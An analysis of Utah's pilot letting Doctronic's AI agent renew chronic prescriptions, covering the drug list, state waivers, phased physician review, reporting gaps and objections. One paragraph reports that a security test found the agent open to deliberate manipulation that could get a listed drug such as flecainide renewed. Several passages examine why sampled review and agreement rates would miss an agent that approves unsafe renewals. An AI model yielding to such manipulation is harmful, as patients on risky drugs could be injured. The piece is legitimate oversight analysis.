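Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes the trial as excluding high-risk medications, but the list of drugs eligible for renewal includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners that such an exclusion should cover. It also includes flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients.

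Two other entries, ketorolac and a headache remedy containing butalbital, are harder to explain. Ketorolac is a strong painkiller, and US labeling limits the tablets to five days of use because of the risk of bleeding and other harm, but the program's shortest renewal is 30 days. The list doesn't specify the form of ketorolac, and a separate rule limits renewals to the accepted standard of care, which should stop the agent from renewing the tablets. Butalbital is a barbiturate that can cause dependence, although the state says the AI won't handle addictive substances.

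### What the state waived

Utah's licensing division agreed not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice when the agent renews a listed drug, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedure. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal if they relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

That may be an attempt to satisfy federal law, which requires a licensed practitioner's order. States can't waive this requirement. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't let AI handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene.

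The waiver doesn't affect patients' right to sue. Doctronic must protect the Office and the licensing division from the cost of any claims, but the agreement doesn't require the company to carry insurance for patients' claims. Politico reported at the launch that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy covering the AI. The company could presumably let that policy lapse or reduce its coverage without breaking the agreement.

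The Office kept the power to end the agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas a medical board usually has to prove misconduct before it revokes a physician's license.

### Physician review and reporting

The agreement reduces physicians' involvement over three phases. The last column of the table uses the 3/*n* rule to show how high the rate of harm could plausibly be even if no harm were recorded.

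| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Harm rates a clean record would rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Above 1.2% |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterward | Above 0.3% |
| 3 | Everyone later | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals | Depends on the number reviewed |

*The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, says instead that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The Office's director can amend the procedure in writing, which might explain the difference. Because the list has nine classes, physicians would check 2,250 renewals, which would provide much better evidence. If the limit is 250 patients in total and only ten of them take blood thinners, finding no harm among those ten would rule out only harm rates above 26%.

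Doctronic must measure how often physicians agree with the agent, but the agreement sets no minimum rate. Under its terms, the agent moves to the next phase once it has handled enough patients, whatever its results. The Office could still step in if the results were bad.

The third phase is weak at finding rare errors. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of them is dangerous. Physicians who sample 5–10% of renewals would see such a case only once every 10 to 20 months on average. A second AI is supposed to review every conversation, but the agreement doesn't state how well this AI detects mistakes.

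Each month Doctronic must tell the Office how many requests the agent approved and denied, how many of those decisions physicians reviewed, and how often the physicians agreed with the agent. It must also report complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who bleeds will probably go to an emergency room, where nobody has a particular reason to notify Doctronic. The Utah Legislature requires the Office to report on the results of its AI trials every year before November 30.

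### Doctronic's study and the first results

Doctronic's application relied on a study that compared the AI's conclusions with those of board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent care telehealth visits. Matt Pavelle, who co-wrote the study, signed the agreement as the company's chief executive. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%, and the researchers found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical information). When the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36.1% of cases.

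Deseret News (2026) reported the company's 99% figure at launch, but the figure is weak evidence for renewals. Urgent care patients come with a new problem, while the agent in Utah has to detect when an old treatment has become unsafe. The measure also seems loose, because in at least 18% of cases the treatment plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. This can be legitimate, since many viral infections call for the same rest and fluids, but it means a match doesn't prove careful reasoning.

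The rate at which the software agrees with physicians will be a poor measure in the pilot as well. If physicians would approve 95% of requests, software that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time and miss every patient who needed to stop taking a medication. The pilot agreement also mentions Doctronic's in-house physicians, who would have a conflict of interest as reviewers and might be influenced by seeing the agent's decision first.

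About three months after the launch, the Office published an update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The pilot was still in its first phase, and neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analyzed the cases where its physicians disagreed with the agent and rated the risk in each as none, minor, or minor to moderate. These results are mildly reassuring, but physicians had authorized every prescription, so they don't show how the agent would perform without that check. If the 250-patient limit applied as written, the pilot had handled fewer than 250 patients.

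A third-party security test found that the system may be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The Office replied that the pilot's guardrails make harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled drugs. Those stops would not block a manipulated request for a listed drug such as flecainide. The Office also received customer support inquiries unrelated to safety and passed them to Doctronic.

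The original agreement ran until October 2026 and allowed one extension of up to 12 months. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as still operating under such an agreement on December 1, so the state presumably granted the extension.

### Which tasks the agent may perform

Vaidya summarizes the AMA's four questions as covering tasks, situations and accountability. Utah's agreement deals best with tasks. The agent may only renew existing prescriptions for listed drugs, and a regulator could check this from the prescriptions alone.

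Whether the task is clinical is more contentious. Doctronic calls renewals "repetitive administrative tasks" in its proposal, but also says the AI will perform a function physicians currently perform. Reviewing side effects and drug interactions before deciding whether treatment should continue is clearly a clinical function, so the AMA's demand for evidence applies.

The agreement doesn't explain why each drug is on the list. The proposal describes them as the most commonly prescribed medications in Utah, but a common drug isn't necessarily safe to renew without a physician. For each drug, the state could publish the reason for including it, the tests a patient needs before a renewal, and the agent's results so far. AMA policy would give specialty societies a large part in choosing the drugs and tests. A cautious version of the program might begin with cholesterol drugs and add blood thinners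 only after good results.

### In which situations it may perform them

The agreement limits the service to Utah residents with verified prescriptions. It describes most of the other situations that call for a physician only in general terms. The agent must escalate a case when its complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", but the agreement doesn't specify them. It also sets no age limit and doesn't name pregnancy as a reason to involve a physician, although lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list, can injure a fetus. Doctronic may well have rules for both and could settle the question by publishing them.

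The best further evidence would be a test on simulated patients whose prescriptions the agent should not renew. An independent group could write 300 such cases, such as a patient on apixaban who mentions black stools, a possible sign of bleeding. If the agent renewed none of them, its true rate of dangerous approvals on similar cases would probably be below 1%. Some of the patients should give vague or wrong answers, as real ones do.

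The agreement also doesn't require Doctronic to tell the physician who first prescribed the drug. That physician may have deliberately let the prescription run out so that the patient would come in for a blood test, and a renewal by the agent could inadvertently defeat that plan. Doctronic limits how many renewals a patient can get before seeing a clinician, but the agreement doesn't state the limit. The program doesn't meet the condition in the AMA's June resolution that AI work at the treating physician's direction, because the physician may not know that the agent is involved.

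### Who is accountable

Under the agreement, Doctronic is "fully responsible" for monitoring and operating the system. That is clearer than most arrangements between a hospital and a software company, and it largely fits the AMA's view that developers should be accountable for autonomous systems. Doctronic both developed and deployed the agent, so it can't blame a separate deployer.

The named prescriber's position is less clear. The state won't discipline her, but a patient could still sue her, and the agreement doesn't specify whether Doctronic would cover her share. An injured patient might also have trouble getting evidence. The agreement exempts the AI from the usual telehealth duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It requires a log of every decision point but gives patients no express right to see it. To settle these points, Doctronic would have to disclose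 its insurance limits and physician contracts, and agree to give patients their logs.

Bruce reports that the four questions are also meant to guide licensing. In Utah the agent has no license, and the Office does much of what a licensing board would do. The Office also has a promotional role. Its *Regulatory Relief Process* describes the program as a way to clear regulatory hurdles and support companies that use AI. The state medical board, whose job is to protect patients, is due to receive the performance results but has no vote on whether the pilot continues.

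### The objections, and the case for access

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the Office, objecting among other things that it had learned of the agreement late. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state sent that response on April 21, and the pilot continued.

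The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspending the program until someone had reviewed its legality, safety and accountability. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, made a milder request in June, urging the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The AMA's objections concern autonomous AI in general, although Tyroch's proposal had cited the Utah pilot.

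The company and the state reply that the existing system also harms patients. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care physicians in at least some areas. It also cites estimates that patients who don't take their medicines as prescribed cost the US $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health spending. The agent could save only a small part of that, because patients also stop taking drugs because of side effects, price or doubts about whether the drugs work.

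In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the law professor Mello gives a better argument for the pilot. Prescribers do many renewals without pay, on top of a heavy administrative load, and many long-term prescriptions hardly change. She concludes that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand".

The price also helps. Doctronic charges $4 for the agent and $39 for a video visit with one of its physicians, according to the company's proposal. But the agent can't help someone who has never had a prescription, and many patients can already get a renewal free by messaging their physician's office.

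Nobody has yet shown that the program improves access. In its update, the Office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. It had heard favorable anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories. A better test would offer the service to a random half of eligible patients, then compare how many days each group went without their drugs and how many patients in each group were hospitalized.

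### New pilots and Utah's draft law

Utah has since expanded its experiment. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports new trials, including prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) names the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic, and says the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Outside evaluators could fix one of the original pilot's main weaknesses if they can search hospital records for injuries that Doctronic would never hear about.

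On November 24 the Office also published a draft bill on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. As Nonalgorithmic explains, a physician's review would count as meaningful only if she evaluated the specific output for the specific patient before it reached the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking a sample or checking afterward would not count. Under that definition, only the first phase of the Doctronic pilot has meaningful review. Systems without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state.

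The draft would also settle much of the accountability question. It would treat anyone who controls such a system, including its developer, as a health care provider whom patients could sue for malpractice. A patient could recover full damages from any one of them, and no agreement with the state could waive that liability.

Outside Utah, the idea exists mostly in model bills. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that writes model legislation for states, would make AI a recognized type of health care provider and set up an advisory board and a trial program. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what AI may do. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's principle, because a regulator with new evidence of harm could have a simple majority for tighter limits and still be unable to impose them. Other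 states have instead passed laws to ensure that only humans hold professional licenses, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.
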